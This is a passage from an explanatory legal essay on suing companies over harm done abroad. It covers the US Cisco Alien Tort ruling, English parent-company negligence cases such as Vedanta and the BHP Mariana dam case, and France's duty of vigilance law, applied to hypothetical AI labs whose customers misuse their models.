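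Justice Sotomayor dissented on both points, and Justices Kagan and Jackson joined her on the 1789 statute. She accused the majority of overruling *Sosa* without admitting it. She argued that Blackstone's three offences are not in the statute's text either, so it makes little sense to allow claims for those offences and no others. She also cited government legal opinions from 1792 saying that foreigners could sue Americans who had abducted slaves from Spanish Florida and French Haiti, a wrong not on Blackstone's list.

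On the torture act, she thought, for example, that an informant who passes on sensitive information so that a torturer can exploit a victim's weaknesses has "subjected" the victim to torture. The majority would probably disagree, which matters for software that compiles profiles of prisoners and their relatives.

The Cisco ruling led to the dismissal of another case within ten weeks. In 2024 a jury had awarded $42 million to three Iraqis formerly imprisoned at Abu Ghraib, finding that CACI, an American military contractor, had conspired to torture and mistreat them. An appeals court upheld the award in March 2026. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) explains that after the Cisco ruling, the plaintiffs tried to save the award by comparing CACI to pirates, who also acted cruelly for profit beyond the reach of any foreign sovereign. The Fourth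 Circuit's *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology, Incorporated* (2026) ordered dismissal on 28 August. One judge wrote separately that piracy means robbery at sea, and that the comparison would allow lawsuits over any modern human rights violation.

### Was the Court right to close the statute?

Lawyers on Cisco's side make two main arguments, one about diplomacy and one about who should write the law. The diplomatic argument has substance even though the defendant is an American company. Judge Christen, who dissented in part in the Ninth Circuit, noted that Cisco could not be an accomplice unless the Chinese Communist Party and its police ministry had broken international law. To hold Cisco liable, a court would have to make that finding about a rival power. Any suit that accused an AI lab of helping a foreign ministry would require the same kind of finding.

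Sotomayor replied that both Congress and the executive had already condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong in public. China had objected to an earlier suit against its officials but filed nothing in this one. The Philippines and Papua New Guinea had urged American courts to hear human rights cases connected with their countries. The executive did side with Cisco before the Supreme Court, so she could not claim that it had no concerns. Still, the evidence better supports letting judges dismiss particular cases that threaten real diplomatic damage, which *Sosa* already allowed, than closing the statute to all such suits.

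Vladeck adds that the objection is strongest when a foreigner sues a foreigner over events abroad, as in *Kiobel*, and that it has almost no force when an American company is accused of torture carried out under American authority. The Abu Ghraib case supports him, because it concerned a Virginia contractor working for the US military and no foreign government was on trial.

The argument about Congress is stronger, because it holds even if the suits do no diplomatic harm. Legislators can decide how much a supplier must know before it is liable, and whether an export licence is a defence. Judges working from one sentence written in 1789 have little to guide them on either question. Barrett is less convincing when she uses the 1991 act as evidence of what Congress wanted, because a House committee said in its report on that act that the older statute should "remain intact" for claims based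 on other rules of international law.

Companies had their own reasons to welcome the ruling. These suits are costly and can last for years whatever their merits, according to *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). The law firm White & Case expects that settlements may also become rarer (*U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability*, 2026). Victims could then lose the most common way they have obtained money from companies.

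### Canada's different answer

Canada's Supreme Court had faced much the same question in *Nevsun Resources v. Araya* (2020). Three Eritreans said their country's military conscription system had forced them to work at a gold mine majority-owned by Nevsun, a company based in British Columbia. They sought damages in British Columbia for forced labour, slavery, cruel treatment and crimes against humanity. Nevsun denied the allegations and asked the courts to throw out the international law claims before trial.

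The Canadian court refused by five votes to four. It reasoned that customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow as binding, is automatically part of Canadian common law unless a statute conflicts with it. Judges routinely develop the common law, so the majority did not think they had to wait for Parliament. It also held that Canadian courts may examine a foreign state's conduct when a claim requires it. The American majority decided nearly the opposite on both points six years later.

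*Nevsun* is a weak precedent, though, because the court decided only that the claims were not bound to fail, and the parties settled in October 2020 on confidential terms. Nobody knows whether the workers could have proved their case, or how a Canadian court would have defined the new torts. The ruling's main effect was to let the claims survive long enough for a settlement. The American statute was also most useful when it did this. Ewell, Hathaway and Nohle saw courts in Britain, France and the Netherlands moving in the same direction as Canada's.

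### What an injured foreigner can still do in the United States

Claims for Blackstone's three offences are still allowed, but those offences cover little that an AI company is likely to do. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *Supreme Court Further Limits Liability Under the ATS and TVPA*, suggests that piracy claims might cover attacks on cargo ships or abuses on fishing boats. An AI lab could conceivably face a claim if its model helped hijackers at sea, but the Court didn't say whether a pirate's accomplice is liable.

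Direct claims of torture have fared better. A federal court in Massachusetts rejected a constitutional challenge to the 1991 act on 9 June 2026 and confirmed that it applies abroad. A month later the Fourth Circuit refused immunity to a former Salvadoran colonel accused of killing Dutch journalists in 1982. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Human Rights Litigation*, a running list of such cases, includes both rulings. Commanders can also be liable for what their subordinates do. In an earlier case, juries awarded $54.6 million against two high-ranking Salvadoran officers on that basis. But these suits can proceed only if an American court has jurisdiction over the officer.

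Ordinary state tort law now offers the best hope of suing a company. Besides their international claims, the Cisco plaintiffs had sued under state law for assault, battery and false imprisonment. Back in the Ninth Circuit, they argue that the 1789 statute still gives federal courts jurisdiction over those claims. They say its text fits because nearly all of them are foreigners and the wrongs were torts that violated international law. Cisco doesn't dispute that reading, but it replies that the Constitution does not allow federal courts to hear state-law claims on this basis, and that the plaintiffs raised the argument too late.

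The two sides filed their briefs on 2 September 2026. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part II* (2026), by a professor who signed a brief for the plaintiffs, argues that the plaintiffs are plainly right because the Supreme Court ruled only on claims that judges create under federal law. If the plaintiffs lose, they would have to take the claims to a state court. A judge in either court would also have to decide whether Californian or Chinese law applies.

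Congress could settle the matter by creating a new cause of action, as it has done for forced labour and trafficking in a statute that covers companies. Before the Cisco ruling, Senators Dick Durbin and Sherrod Brown proposed to state expressly that the 1789 statute applies abroad, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Durbin, Brown Introduce Legislation To Clarify Critical Tool*. That would have removed the limit set in *Kiobel*, but a bill would now also have to specify which abuses people can sue over and, if it is to cover suppliers, allow suits for aiding those abuses.

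### An AI lab in Cisco's position

In the earlier example, a police force used an American lab's model to rank likely protest organisers and arrested 200 of them. Suppose officers then tortured some of the prisoners, and one survivor wants to sue the lab.

Her claim under the 1789 statute would fail, because torture is not one of Blackstone's three offences. She would lose whatever the lab knew, even if its engineers had tuned the model to find dissidents and its sales staff had promised that it would, which is roughly what the Falun Gong plaintiffs alleged. She could sue only individuals under the 1991 act, and supplying the list would probably not count as subjecting her to torture.

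Before June 2026 she would have had a serious argument, and in one respect it would have been stronger than that of the people who sued Cisco. They had to show that Cisco's help came from the United States, and they relied on the work of its engineers in San Jose. If the lab hosts its model on American servers, it produces each ranking in the United States, long after the original sale.

She would have found it harder to prove what the lab knew. The complaint against Cisco described a system built for a named purpose. A model that thousands of customers reach through the same website looks more like the routers that Cisco's lawyer talked about. The lab's knowledge would be easier to prove if it had signed a custom contract with the police, or had received a letter from the victims and ignored it.

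The same questions of knowledge and assistance would arise under state law. The survivor could sue for battery and false imprisonment in California, where an American lab has property that a court can seize. The arrests were legal where they happened, so her false imprisonment claim could fail if the court applied that country's law. The torture may well be illegal there too, so battery is the stronger claim. She would have to prove that the lab gave the police substantial help with the torture. Courts can order a company to hand over records, but usually only once a case is under way. The Cisco plaintiffs waited twelve years for the ruling that revived their suit, and a lab that keeps usage logs for 30 days would have deleted the relevant ones long before then.

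A damages suit has an advantage over the June 2026 order against Anthropic. It concerns one customer's conduct, so a court can hold the lab responsible without cutting off everyone else who uses the model. A lab that expects to pay damages for ignoring warnings may also drop a police customer before the next 200 arrests. That incentive is now much weaker. Export controls still apply, and nobody yet knows how state courts will treat these claims, so the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* goes a little too far in arguing that the Court has in effect freed American companies to help repressive governments watch their citizens. But a foreigner who wants damages from an American lab must now rely mostly on the ordinary law of negligence and assault, the kind of law that English courts have been willing to apply to parent companies for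 harm done abroad.

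## When is a parent company liable for harm done by its business abroad?

Multinational companies mostly operate abroad through subsidiaries, which are legally separate companies even when the parent owns every share. A shareholder is not normally liable for a company's wrongs, so villagers whose river a subsidiary had polluted could traditionally sue only the subsidiary. Over the past decade, English courts have let several groups of foreigners sue the parent as well. The claimants argue that the parent helped run the business and therefore owed them its own duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm them.

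Negligence claims avoid most of the obstacles that defeated the Falun Gong practitioners who sued Cisco, because they don't depend on international law or on a right to sue that only a legislature can create. In November 2025, one such claim led to a judgment against the mining company BHP over a dam collapse in Brazil. But BHP has not yet had to pay damages, and the law is much less settled when the wrongdoer is a customer rather than a subsidiary, as it usually would be for an AI lab.

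### Getting a foreign dispute into an English court

The leading case began in July 2015, when about 1,800 Zambian villagers sued, saying that toxic waste from the Nchanga Copper Mine had poisoned the water they drank and farmed with. The mine belonged to a Zambian company, Konkola Copper Mines, whose ultimate parent, Vedanta Resources, was incorporated in the United Kingdom. The UK Supreme Court's *Vedanta Resources PLC and another (Appellants) v Lungowe and others (Respondents)* (2019) let the case go ahead in England.

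The villagers first served their claim on Vedanta in England, which they could do as of right because the company was domiciled there. They then got the court's permission to add its Zambian subsidiary as a "necessary or proper party". Ashurst's *Parent Company Liability post-Vedanta*, a law firm's review of the later cases, calls this "piggyback" jurisdiction. It works only if the claim against the parent is real, so companies tend to argue that the parent did nothing that could make it liable. Most of the law on parents' duties comes from these early arguments about where to hold the trial.

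Finally, the villagers had to show a real risk that they would not get substantial justice at home. The Supreme Court thought Zambia was clearly the natural place for the case, especially as Vedanta had offered to face the claim there. It also accepted that Zambia's judges were independent. But the villagers were extremely poor and could not get legal aid, and Zambian law did not allow lawyers to work for a fee that depended on winning. Few legal teams in the country had the experience to run such a large case against a rich opponent.

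In an earlier Zambian case involving the same mine, about 2,000 people sued over a discharge in 2006 but could afford medical evidence for only 12 of them. Zambia's Supreme Court dismissed the other claims for lack of proof, according to passages of the English judgment quoted in Leigh Day's *Supreme Court rules Zambian villagers’ case against Vedanta must be heard* (2019), a press release from the villagers' lawyers.

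The rules have since become slightly less favourable to claimants. In 2019 an EU regulation still stopped English courts from declining a claim against an English company because another country was more suitable. Since Brexit, a parent company can itself argue that the case should be heard elsewhere. The appliance maker Dyson argued this in a case brought by migrant workers from factories in Malaysia and lost, partly because the workers would have had weaker legal help there than the company. According to Pinsent Masons, another law firm, the Supreme Court refused to hear Dyson's appeal.

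### What makes a parent responsible

Owning a subsidiary lets a parent company control it, but under *Vedanta* ownership alone does not create a duty to people outside the company. The duty depends on how far the parent took over, supervised or advised on the activity that did the harm. The Supreme Court treated this as a question of fact under the ordinary law of negligence and refused to make a special rule for corporate groups.

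It applied the same approach in *Okpabi v Shell* (2021), a claim by two Nigerian communities over pollution from pipelines that Shell's local subsidiary ran. The court described four ways in which a parent might come to owe a duty, and warned against treating them as a complete list:

- The parent manages the activity itself, or shares the management with the subsidiary.
- It gives the subsidiary bad advice, or issues a group-wide policy with a dangerous mistake in it that the subsidiary then follows.
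- It issues a policy and takes active steps, such as training and enforcement, to make sure that the subsidiary carries it out.
- It tells the public that it supervises the subsidiary to that degree, even if it does not.

An older asbestos case shows how a parent company's bad policy can create a duty of care. Cape made asbestos products in open-sided factories, which let the dust escape, and a subsidiary kept working the same way after taking over the business. A court held Cape liable to the subsidiary's employees. In *Vedanta*, Lord Briggs saw no reason for a different result if a parent had spread the same unsafe method to subsidiaries around the world.

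In *Vedanta*, the parent company had published a sustainability report that said its board oversaw all its subsidiaries and discussed particular problems at the Zambian mine. Lord Briggs thought such published statements were enough by themselves to make the claim arguable.

However, both groups of claimants had to show only that their case was arguable. In *Okpabi*, the lower courts erred by weighing disputed evidence before Shell had handed over its internal documents. Simmons & Simmons' *Parent company liability for overseas environmental and human harm* (2026) points out that none of the main English decisions binds a later court on when a parent is liable, because each either was a preliminary ruling or applied foreign law.

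### The Mariana dam case

On 5 November 2015 the Fundão dam near Mariana, in south-east Brazil, collapsed and released about 40 million cubic metres of mining waste. The collapse killed 19 people and destroyed homes and much of the surrounding environment. Samarco, a Brazilian company, owned and ran the dam. The Brazilian miner Vale owned half of Samarco, and BHP owned the other half through a chain of subsidiaries.

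Brazilian claimants sued two BHP parent companies, one British and one Australian, in England in 2018. A High Court judge threw the case out in 2020 as "irredeemably unmanageable" because of its size and the similar claims under way in Brazil. The Court of Appeal at first refused to hear an appeal but, unusually, reopened that decision and revived the claim in July 2022. More than 600,000 people, businesses, churches, towns and Indigenous communities eventually joined, making it probably the largest group claim ever to come before an English court.

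The first trial ran from October 2024 to March 2025 and dealt only with liability. Both sides agreed that Brazilian law applied. On 14 November 2025, Mrs Justice O'Farrell found BHP liable on two grounds, which Ashurst's *Mass tort claims in England* sets out in detail.

One ground for holding BHP liable was strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. Brazilian environmental law makes a "polluter" pay for the damage, and the term includes anyone indirectly responsible for the polluting activity. The judge looked at how far BHP controlled Samarco, took part in its work, financed it and profited from it. BHP and Vale chose Samarco's board between them. BHP paid for major projects and audited the company's finances and engineering. Every month its staff sent Samarco spreadsheets with deadlines on costs, production, risks and critical incidents. The judge concluded that BHP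 was involved in Samarco "at every level".

The judge also found BHP liable for fault. The dam was already dangerous in August 2014, more than a year before it gave way, and the judge found that BHP knew or should have known this. Reports had recommended ways to reduce the danger, but nobody had completed the work. The judge did not find that BHP had abused its power as a controlling shareholder, so the claimants lost on that point.

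The Court of Appeal refused BHP permission to appeal on all five of its grounds on 6 May 2026. Hausfeld's *Mariana Dam Collapse* explains that English courts treat foreign law as a matter of fact for expert witnesses to prove, and that appeal judges seldom disturb findings of fact. Treating foreign law this way protected the judgment but also limits its value as a precedent. Linklaters' *English court finds BHP liable for Brazilian dam collapse* stresses that the judgment applies Brazilian law to Brazilian facts. An English judge deciding a case like *Vedanta* under negligence law might find the reasoning about control useful, but would not have to follow it.

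The claimants are still a long way from compensation. The second trial, on what kinds of loss they can recover, was due to start in October 2026. It is now due to run from April 2027 to March 2028, according to *UK Group Action*, BHP's own account of the case. In a third phase, which has no date yet, each claimant will have to prove an individual loss.

Many of the victims have settled their claims in Brazil. In October 2024, the month the English trial opened, BHP, Vale and Samarco agreed on a R$170 billion (US$32 billion) package with the Brazilian authorities. The English court has upheld the releases that people signed in Brazil in return for full compensation. BHP expects this to cut the number of claimants from about 620,000 to 340,000. *Justiça inglesa mantém escritório em ação bilionária da tragédia de Mariana* (Caixeta, 2026) still put the figure above 400,000 in October.

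BHP argues that Brazil offers victims the better route. BHP has an interest in saying so, but victims have been paid sooner in Brazil. One Brazilian programme made more than 303,000 payments between February 2025 and March 2026, averaging about R$37,000 (some US$7,000), while victims have received nothing from the English case in eight years. The English case may still have helped people who never joined it, since a company facing a trial in London has more reason to settle in Brazil. The timing of the 2024 agreement fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

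The size of the claim has also attracted investors. *Private Credit Investors Clash Over £36 Billion BHP Dam Collapse Litigation* (de Paoli and Trivedi, 2026) reported that two investment firms were backing rival teams of lawyers. One of them, Gramercy, had put hundreds of millions of dollars into the case. In September a committee representing the claimants announced that it had dismissed their law firm, Pogust Goodhead, but the High Court ruled on 12 October that the committee had no power to do so. The Court of Appeal has agreed to hear a challenge to that ruling, according to *Fight for control of Mariana Dam litigation heads to Court of Appeal* (Rose, 2026). BHP complains that the dispute has disrupted preparations for the next trial.

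### How long the cases take

The other important cases have also been slow, and most of those that finished ended without a ruling against the parent. The Dutch case began in 2008, when four Nigerian farmers and a Dutch environmental group sued Shell in The Hague over oil spills.

| Case | Started | Time taken | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vedanta*: pollution from a Zambian copper mine | 2015 | About 5½ years | Settled with no admission of liability |
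| *Okpabi*: pollution from Shell pipelines in Nigeria | 2015 | 11 years so far | Trial expected in 2027 |
| *Mariana*: dam collapse in Brazil | 2018 | 8 years so far | BHP liable; damages undecided |
| *Limbu v Dyson*: forced labour claims in Malaysia | 2022 | About 4 years | Settled with no admission of liability |
| *Brazil Iron*: pollution from a Brazilian iron mine | By early 2025 | Unfinished | English courts accepted the case |
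| Nigerian farmers v Shell (Netherlands) | 2008 | 14 years | Settled for €15 million with no admission of liability |

Before *Mariana*, the Nigerian farmers who sued Shell in the Netherlands came closest to a final judgment against a parent. In 2021 an appeal court in The Hague held Shell's Nigerian subsidiary liable for two of the spills. It also found that the parent had owed a duty to ensure that one pipeline had a leak detection system, and ordered the companies to install one. That order may have helped people living along the pipeline more than the compensation did, because it addressed future spills.

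No court has yet made the parent company in any of these six cases pay damages, but the *Vedanta* claimants did reach a settlement. It covered more than 2,500 villagers, including 643 children, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Vedanta Resources PLC and another (Appellants) v Lungowe and others (Respondents)*. The terms of such settlements are usually secret, so other companies learn little about how much carelessness could cost them.

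Delay can also defeat a claim. In a separate case, more than 27,000 people sued Shell over a 2011 oil spill off the Nigerian coast. The UK Supreme Court held in 2023 that they had sued too late under Nigerian law, because the spill was a single event and not a continuing wrong.

The English route has a large advantage for people who need evidence, because each side has to disclose relevant internal documents once a case is properly under way. BHP's monthly spreadsheets came to light this way. But disclosure comes late. The villagers in *Vedanta* spent almost four years arguing about where to sue. A mining company still has its engineering reports after that long, but an AI lab will probably no longer have its usage logs unless somebody tells it in time to preserve them.

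### When a customer does the harm

The typical AI case would involve a customer that the lab does not own. English law generally does not make anyone pay for harm that a third party does, but there are exceptions. A shipping case, *Begum v Maran*, tested how far they go.

Mohammed Khalil Mollah died on 30 March 2018 when he fell from an oil tanker that he was helping to demolish on a beach in Bangladesh. His widow, Hamida Begum, sued Maran (UK), an English shipbroker in the same group as the tanker's owner. Maran had arranged the sale of the ship, at the end of its working life, to a middleman rather than directly to a yard. The middleman, a cash buyer, took delivery in Singapore and sent the ship to be broken up.

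The widow argued that Maran had complete control of the sale and knew where the ship would end up. Lord Justice Coulson (2021), in *Hamida Begum (on behalf of MD Khalil Mollah) v Maran (UK) Ltd*, explained how she could show this from the contract. The buyer paid over $16 million, at the high end of the range, and the tanker had only a modest amount of fuel left. Both facts pointed to Bangladesh, where yards paid more because they spent almost nothing on safety. Workers there took ships apart by hand without cranes, scaffolding or harnesses. China was the only realistic place to dismantle a tanker of that size in safe conditions.

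She made two arguments for a duty of care. The first relied on the general principle that people must take care not to injure those whom their acts will foreseeably affect. The second was that Maran had created a danger and so had to answer for what a third party then did. The trial judge was unimpressed by the first argument, but neither he nor the Court of Appeal would say that the claim was bound to fail. The appeal court called it an "unusual extension" of existing law, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's commentary. Even so, Coulson thought that Maran could and should have insisted on a sale to a yard with proper working practices.

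The widow may have lost in the end on a separate issue, the time limit for suing. Bangladeshi law gave her one year, and she started her claim 12 days late. The Court of Appeal sent that issue back to the High Court on narrow grounds, and CMS's *The law of tort does not stand still* warned that the case might fail because of it. No higher court has since decided whether a seller in Maran's position owes the duty.

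*Limbu v Dyson* could have helped to settle a similar question, whether a company owes a duty to its supplier's workers. The 24 claimants had worked in factories owned and operated by ATA, a Malaysian company that supplied Dyson but did not belong to it. According to Leigh Day's *Migrant workers issue legal claim against Dyson for alleged forced labour* (2022), they alleged forced labour and shifts of 12 hours or more without toilet breaks. Dyson (2026) announced a settlement on 26 February, denying all liability and citing the expense of litigation. The settlement left the question of duty unanswered, which Mishcon de Reya's *Responsibility without liability* (2026) describes as one of the novel questions the claim had raised.

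The reasoning in *Vedanta* arguably already extends this far. If a parent's duty comes from what it did and said rather than from its shareholding, then a company that supervises an independent business just as closely should owe the same duty. Opinio Juris' *Implication of UK Supreme Court decision in Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019) explored that possibility for supply chains within two weeks of the judgment. The argument is harder to apply to sellers, because few of them run their customers' operations the way parents often run their subsidiaries'.

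An AI lab is in some ways more exposed to liability than Maran was. Maran lost control of the tanker on delivery, but a lab that hosts its model provides the service again with each request and can stop at any time. But the harm was easier to foresee in Maran's case, because a worn-out tanker with a high price and little fuel had one likely destination. A general-purpose model has many harmless uses, so a court would want to know why the lab should have expected this customer to do harm.

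### An English AI company and a wrongful refusal of benefits

Suppose a London company develops a model, and its subsidiary in another country sells access to a contractor that runs disability benefits for the government there. The contractor uses the model to flag doubtful claims, and its staff stop payment on every flagged claim. Over a year, 30,000 people who qualify for the benefit lose an average of £1,500. Some can no longer afford medicine and become seriously ill.

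The claimants could serve the parent in London and ask the court to add the subsidiary and the contractor. They would have a good chance of keeping the case in England if they were poor and could not pay to bring it at home. If a government ministry ran the benefits itself, state immunity would probably keep both the ministry and its files on why each person lost their money out of the case.

**Control.** The claimants could easily connect the parent lab with the model, since the lab trained it and runs it on its own servers. But the contractor decided to stop the payments. If the contractor had only opened a standard business account, the lab would have had no more say in those decisions than a company that sells spreadsheet software. The case against the lab would be much stronger if its engineers had chosen the threshold for flagging claims, advised the contractor that it could do without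 human checks, and reviewed the results each month. The lab would then have been doing for its customer roughly what BHP did for Samarco.

To prove **foreseeability**, the claimants would have to show that a sensible company in the lab's position would have seen the danger. Letters from a disability charity would help, as would test results showing that the model often misread medical records in the local language. The contract itself might also show that the danger was foreseeable, as it did in *Begum*. If the lab knew that the contractor earned a bonus for every claim it refused, the lab should have expected wrongful refusals.

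**Causation.** Without the model, the contractor might have refused many of the same people or bought a rival model. Refusal rates before and after it adopted the system would show the overall effect, but not which of the 30,000 people lost out because of the model. Each claimant might have to prove causation individually, as in the third phase of *Mariana*.

**Governing law.** An English court would normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, including its time limits, and which law applies could decide the case. English negligence law seldom compensates people who have lost only money unless the defendant took on some responsibility towards them, and these claimants never dealt with the lab. Under similar rules, the people who fell ill would have a much better claim than those who lost only money. Another country's law might be more favourable to claimants, as Brazil's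 was in making BHP liable without fault.

**Funding.** The whole group in the AI case lost £45 million. Solicitors Journal's *Município de Mariana v BHP Group* reported that in January 2026 the High Court ordered BHP to pay £43 million as a first payment towards the claimants' legal costs for the liability stage. The AI case would be smaller and should cost far less, perhaps with a few test claimants representing the rest. But an investor would still have to risk a large sum on an untested duty of care for a share of £45 million. Many investors would probably decline, and almost all would if the contractor had wrongly refused only 500 people.

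The example also assumes an English parent, which few leading AI labs have. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent, Alphabet, is American. Ashurst expects that claimants could serve a foreign parent at a place of business in England and then add its subsidiaries to the claim, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have London offices. For now, the natural place to sue an American lab is the United States, but courts there have been more willing than English courts to send foreign claimants' cases back to their home countries. In 1986, a federal judge in New York dismissed the claims of victims of the gas leak at Union Carbide's subsidiary in Bhopal because India was the better place to hear them.

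### Does the law reward companies for not looking?

If liability depends on supervision, a company's lawyers may advise it to supervise less. Brick Court Chambers' *From Vedanta to Mariana* (2026) calls this a paradox, because strong central oversight may prevent accidents but also produces evidence that the parent was in control. Law firms' advice to clients shows that the worry is real. Simmons & Simmons tells parent companies to be mindful of how far they intervene in subsidiaries, and to keep records of their involvement "or lack thereof". Ashurst presents limited intervention as one of two reasonable strategies.

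Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that a lab's foreign customer will do £100 million of harm, and a 20% chance that a court would then make the lab pay. The lab's expected bill is £2 million. Monitoring would cut the chance of harm to 4%, but because it is evidence of control, it would raise the chance of having to pay to 80%. Expected harm would fall from £10 million to £4 million, but the lab's expected bill would rise to £3.2 million, so a lab that cared only about its legal bill would not monitor.

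Under the fourth route in *Okpabi*, a parent company that publicly claims to supervise a subsidiary but fails to do so may still be liable because, as Lord Briggs put it, the omission "may constitute the abdication of a responsibility which it has publicly undertaken". AI labs make many public promises about preventing misuse. This rule gives them a reason to keep those promises, but also to promise less. The law firm Ashurst therefore warns companies not to claim more control than they have.

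A duty of care requires only reasonable care, so a lab that monitors its customers and acts sensibly on what it finds has usually met it, even if some harm gets through. BHP's audits and spreadsheets helped the claimants prove control, but the court found BHP at fault because nobody had acted on warnings. In the invented example, if careful monitoring cut the chance of having to pay from 80% to 40%, the expected bill would be £1.6 million, and monitoring would be the cheaper choice. English courts have so far decided too few of these cases for a company to know which figure is closer to the truth. Under strict liability like Brazil's, by contrast, control can be enough to make even a careful company pay.

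A company that makes no promises about its business abroad and does not monitor it may escape liability under *Vedanta* altogether. An AI lab can avoid monitoring unusually easily. It can sell through a cloud provider that keeps the logs, or install the model on the customer's own systems, and then truthfully say that it could not have seen what the customer was doing. *Begum* suggests that the lab might still be liable for what it knew when it made the sale, but that duty remains unproven. Kotzamani (2026), in *Parent liability after Mariana v BHP*, argues that the law on corporate groups needs structural reform. Judges can do only part of that, because they have to wait for someone to suffer harm and find the money to sue. A legislature can require companies to look for possible harm in advance, whether or not they already supervise the business that might cause it, and France and the European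 Union have passed laws that do this.

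## Do laws that require companies to prevent harm abroad work better than lawsuits?

Since 2017 France has required its largest companies to look for serious harm in their business abroad and publish a plan to prevent it. Parliament had in mind the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which killed more than a thousand people in workshops making clothes for international brands. A court can order a company to improve its plan before anyone is harmed, and victims can sue for damages.

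In March 2026 a Paris court used this law to make a French cosmetics company pay workers whom its Turkish subsidiary had dismissed. The English cases against parent companies have not yet produced a similar award. But only six of the 81 former employees who sued in Paris got anything, €8,000 each. The law also doesn't cover Mistral, France's leading AI developer, because Mistral has too few employees. A wider EU directive will cover at least some of the big American labs from July 2029, but it probably won't cover most of what their customers do with a model.

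### What the French law requires

The law applies to companies based in France that have at least 5,000 employees there, or at least 10,000 worldwide, counting their subsidiaries. The Paris Court of Justice's *Judgment delivered on 25 June 2026* (2026) sets out the full text. Each company must write a "vigilance plan" on serious risks to human rights, health, safety and the environment. The plan has to cover the company's own activities, those of the companies it controls, and those of its regular suppliers and subcontractors. It must contain:

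- a map that identifies, analyses and ranks the risks
- regular checks on subsidiaries, suppliers and subcontractors
- suitable action to reduce the risks or prevent serious harm
- a way for people to raise the alarm, set up in consultation with trade unions
- a system for monitoring whether the measures work.

The company must publish the plan and carry it out. It must take reasonable measures but does not have to guarantee that no harm will occur.

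No regulator checks the plans, but a union, campaign group or anyone else with a legitimate interest can send the company a formal notice. If the company hasn't complied after three months, they can ask the Paris Court of Justice to order compliance, and the court can add a penalty for each day of delay. The first full ruling came in December 2023, more than six years after the law passed, when the court told the postal group La Poste to revise its plan. An appeal court upheld that order in June 2025. Neither court imposed a financial penalty, according to Gide's *First judgment on the merits based on the French “duty of vigilance” Law*.

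To win damages, a claimant has to prove that the company broke its duty, that the claimant suffered harm, and that complying would have prevented the harm. France's Constitutional Council required in 2017 a direct causal link between the breach and the harm, so a parent company is not automatically liable for whatever its subsidiaries do. Gibson Dunn's *France* (2026) notes that people who only want compensation can sue without sending a formal notice first.

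### The Yves Rocher judgment

The Yves Rocher group bought a controlling stake in two Turkish cosmetics companies in 2012. Early in 2018 the union Petrol-İş began recruiting at their factory in Gebze, and by April it had signed up 157 of the 379 workers. Local managers disputed the union's right to represent the workers. By September the subsidiary had dismissed at least 132 union members, and Turkish labour inspectors had concluded that it was repressing the union.

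The French parent's first two vigilance plans covered only suppliers and purchasing. The company argued that it had started where the risks were highest and meant to add its subsidiaries later. The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris accepted in *Jugement rendu le 12 Mars 2026* (2026) that a company may rank its risks, but not that it may leave out all its subsidiaries.

One of the company's main defences was that Turkish law applied and that its two-year time limit had run out. EU rules normally apply the law of the country where the damage happened. Under a similar rule in England, the Bangladeshi shipbreaker's widow had brought her claim 12 days too late. But the EU rules also let judges apply a law that their own country considers crucial to its public interest, whatever the foreign law may be. The Paris judges decided that the vigilance law was such a law because parliament had clearly meant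 people harmed abroad to be able to use it. French law gave the workers five years, which the judges counted from June 2020, when the company published its plans and the workers could first see what was missing.

That point of law helps foreign claimants a great deal. It did much less for the people in the case.

| Former employees | What happened to their claims |
|---|---|
| 72 | Barred, because they had accepted a settlement with the Turkish subsidiary in 2019 |
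| 1 | Failed, because he had already won in Turkey and did not prove any further harm |
| 2 | Failed, because they gave the court identity cards but no account of how they lost their jobs |
| 6 | Won €5,000 each for the violation of their union rights and €3,000 for lost employment |

The women had asked for €70,000 each and the men for €45,000. The union received €40,000, and two French campaign groups each received the €1 they had requested.

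In *The Promise and the Limits of the Yves Rocher Judgement* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), the Turkish lawyer Pınar Kara objects to how the ruling treated the 72 workers who had settled with their employer. She argues that they settled over their jobs, while the parent company had broken a different duty under a different law. She has a point about the violation of their union rights, which is a different harm from lost wages. A dismissed worker who needs money will usually take a settlement now over a French lawsuit that may take years, and under the ruling, accepting the settlement can also end the claim against the parent. However, the settlement reached 126 people within about a year of the first dismissals. The six who won in Paris were not part of it and waited until 2026 for a judgment.

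### Would a better plan have saved their jobs?

The judges thought so. A consultant's report from before the 2012 purchase had warned that Turkish companies tended to resist unions, and had named Petrol-İş as the union likely to appear. Emails from April 2018 showed that the parent company feared labour costs might rise by 40%. The company also said it had reacted at once with an action plan in June 2018, and the judges took this as an admission that it had the power to step in.

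Bright, da Graça Pires and Jouen, in *The Yves Rocher Judgment*, call this reasoning on causation perhaps the most innovative part of the ruling, and the most contested. The company had argued that a better plan would at most have improved the workers' chances. Its argument was stronger than the judges acknowledged. Five of the six successful claimants lost their jobs in 2019, after the parent had audited the factory and changed its management, so the parent's intervention did not stop the dismissals. The sixth lost his in March 2018, about six weeks before the shareholders' meeting that received the first plan. The April emails also suggest that the parent already knew about the danger to the union and was mainly concerned about the cost of wages, so writing the risk into a plan might not have changed its decisions.

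Still, the ruling deals with a problem that the English cases left open. Under the *Vedanta* test, a parent company that stays out of its subsidiary's business may owe the victims nothing, which gives it a reason not to look for problems there. The French court held that failing to look for them breached the law. The judges relied partly on public reports by the International Labour Organization about anti-union practices in Turkey, so a company can't protect itself simply by commissioning no reports of its own.

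### TotalEnergies and its customers' emissions

The French law mentions a company's subsidiaries and suppliers but not its customers, so it may not cover an AI lab's customers. An oil case was the first in which a court considered whether the law covers customers.

Four environmental groups and the City of Paris wanted the energy company TotalEnergies to deal with climate change in its vigilance plan. The plan already covered emissions from the company's own operations, which came to 34 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024. It left out the 342 million tonnes emitted by customers burning its oil and gas, known as Scope 3 emissions. TotalEnergies said it had no control over its customers.

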